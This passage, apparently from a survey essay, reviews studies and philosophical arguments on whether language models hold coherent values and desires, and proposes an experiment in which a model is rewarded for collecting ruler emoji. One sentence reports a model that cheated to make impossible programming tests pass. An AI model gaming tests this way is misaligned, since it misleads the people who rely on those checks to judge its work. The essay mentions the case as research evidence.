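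For GPT-4o, a scale fitted to some of its choices correctly predicted 92.0% of others. The same procedure correctly predicted 50.3% of the choices of a program that answered at random. The choices of models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to fit a single scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of preferences were circular, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

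Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that researchers can fit a scale to many sets of choices, and that real values should also extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The versions might range from a country lifting a minor restriction on speech to one guaranteeing complete freedom of speech. The study compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model with coherent values prefers the fourth version to a free holiday, it should also prefer the fifth to the holiday.

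Across 100 ladders and 16 model variants, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went backwards. Confusion about the ladders can't explain this, because models comparing two versions from the same ladder chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The largest of three GPT-5.4 models was less coherent than the middle one, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Letting the models reason before they answered helped more, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%.

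These results conflict less than they appear to. A sequence fails if it goes backwards at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going backwards, only 0.92⁶ = 61% of sequences would pass, even though 92% of steps would be in order. The models' choices also mostly moved in the right direction as the versions improved. So the models have fairly strong general leanings but make many mistakes between neighboring versions.

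Other studies vary how the question is asked. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asks a model to choose between every pair of items, using four wordings and both orders, and finds that several rankings together predict its choices better than a single ranking does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes depends partly on whether the model is allowed to answer "equal" or "it depends". A forced choice makes a model express a preference even if it is indifferent.

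| Study | What changes from one question to the next | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The pair of outcomes, and their order | One scale predicts 92.0% of GPT-4o's new choices |
| Ajayi and colleagues | How good one of the outcomes is | 59.5% of sequences never go backwards |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | The wording and the order | Several rankings predict choices better than one |
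| *Mind the Gap* | The answers that the model may give | The gap between stated values and choices changes |

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders in which a pair of options can be presented before they looked for a scale. This removes order bias, but it also hides some of the instability that the rewording studies measure. A man who always picks whichever of two dishes the waiter mentions first would look indifferent between them.

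Rewording a choice affects people's answers too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose the safe programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tries similar changes of framing on language models. The people in the 1981 experiment surely had desires about whether others lived, so sensitivity to wording can't by itself show that a model has none.

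The subjects on which the models were inconsistent are more revealing. Without reasoning, their sequences stayed in order 68% of the time for outcomes about life and species, but only 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are inconsistent about these subjects because people disagree about them and the training text contains all sides. This fits the view that models reproduce human values better than the view that they have settled values of their own. But a person raised among relatives who argued about religion might also be inconsistent about it.

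All these methods also assume that choices in a questionnaire reflect consistent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checked its method by training an open model to have a known attitude to risk. The method recovered that attitude from choices the model had never seen in training, so it can detect a consistent preference when one exists. In *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*, Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said they liked with what they did in a virtual environment, including when acting on a preference meant giving something up, and found a notable degree of agreement. A stated preference is harder to dismiss as a manner of speaking if the model still acts on it when that requires a sacrifice.

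### Whether the models have desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They think language models probably have the representations, but they found the evidence inconclusive on whether chatbots act consistently enough to have the dispositions. This consistency means, for example, that someone who wants coffee will try another café if the first is closed, and will still want it if a friend describes coffee in different words.

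Newer evidence suggests that language models can pass the first half of the coffee test. In Anthropic's impossible programming tasks, the model tried one approach after another, and eventually cheated, to get the tests to pass. It pursued a goal flexibly, even if the user set that goal. The second half is harder for the models because a new wording or a new character can change what they choose. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which Goldstein also co-wrote, argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to almost every theory it considers, including a version of the action account. Language agents are programs that give a language model a memory and a way to act on plans, which may supply some of the stability that a chatbot lacks.

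Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further, arguing that language models have the whole range of mental states, including desires. They start from ordinary descriptions of what the models do, such as answering a question or making a suggestion, and argue that these descriptions imply other mental states. On their view, answering a question is an intentional act, and acting intentionally involves wanting some result. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting the next token, because a person is also "just" a collection of cells, and neither description rules out a mind.

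They are right about "just", but the parts of the package are easier to separate than they allow. People say that a satellite navigator suggests a route and that a cash machine refuses a card, and these descriptions are useful without implying that either machine wants anything. A language model does far more than a navigator, so such descriptions may be literally true of it, but the evidence for that has to come from what the model does rather than from the verbs people use to describe it.

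Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in 2024 whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A library passes on what its authors meant without meaning anything itself. Lederman and Mahowald think much of what models write could get its meaning from human authors in this way. They see a difficulty when a model invents a name for something new and keeps using it, because no author ever used that name for that thing. One solution is that the model intends to refer to the thing, and so has beliefs and desires.

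They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. They don't commit to this view, and they point out that even very simple creatures could qualify. The chess program with a formula written by its programmers might qualify too, because the best way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to win. So on this view language models may well have desires, but this wouldn't make them very different from a chess program.

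Keith Frankish, who describes such systems as rich in knowledge and poor in wants, takes a middle position. He suggests that a chatbot plays a "chat game" in which its only aim is to make a suitable reply. It may have a great many beliefs, but anything else it appears to want is a move in the game. On this view, Gemma aims to play its part well, whether the part is a helpful assistant or an evil character. This explains Gilg and colleagues' result. It less easily explains why OLMo cancels unhappy steering without being asked to, unless resetting a faulty system is also a suitable reply.

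Sceptics think we shouldn't attribute even one desire to language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. A common sceptical view is that models reproduce human evaluations without making any of their own. Much of the evidence fits this view. The emotion patterns and the general sense of good and bad come from pretraining on human text and follow whichever character the model is writing, and the models' inconsistencies seem to mirror ours.

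The answer depends, though, on whether an evaluation keeps guiding what the model does when the user, the wording and the character no longer call for it. The example of the border collies suggests that where the evaluation came from can't settle the question.

### An experiment with rulers

A test of this should use something that human writing gives no reason to want. Han and his colleagues' ruler emoji is nearly ideal. Suppose developers trained a model by rewarding it for collecting rulers, then stopped the rewards and gave it unrelated jobs, such as booking flights, in which it could occasionally get rulers by spending extra time or money.

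If the model only forecasts success, it should correctly identify that rulers used to earn rewards, and ignore them. If it only reproduces human evaluation, it should treat them as ordinary stationery. If it has Frankish's single aim of replying well, it should collect them only when that makes for a good reply. But if it sought out rulers, found new ways to get them when the old ones stopped working, and kept doing so across different characters and instructions, even when its work suffered, a desire for rulers would be the best explanation. The main rival explanation would be habit, which the model's use of new ways to get rulers would help to rule out.

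The researchers could then look for the pattern behind this behaviour and silence it. If the model stopped collecting rulers but still knew where they were and, like KD, could still solve problems, the pattern would be functioning as a desire. If the model's general competence collapsed, as happened when Xu and colleagues silenced value neurons, the result would be hard to interpret.

Nobody has run the full experiment, but Han has made a start. When a reader asked whether the trained models valued the rewarded emoji, he replied that he had tried some questions about this, with unclear results. He thought it was probably a null result and that the models didn't "like" the emoji outside the maze, but he hadn't studied it rigorously.
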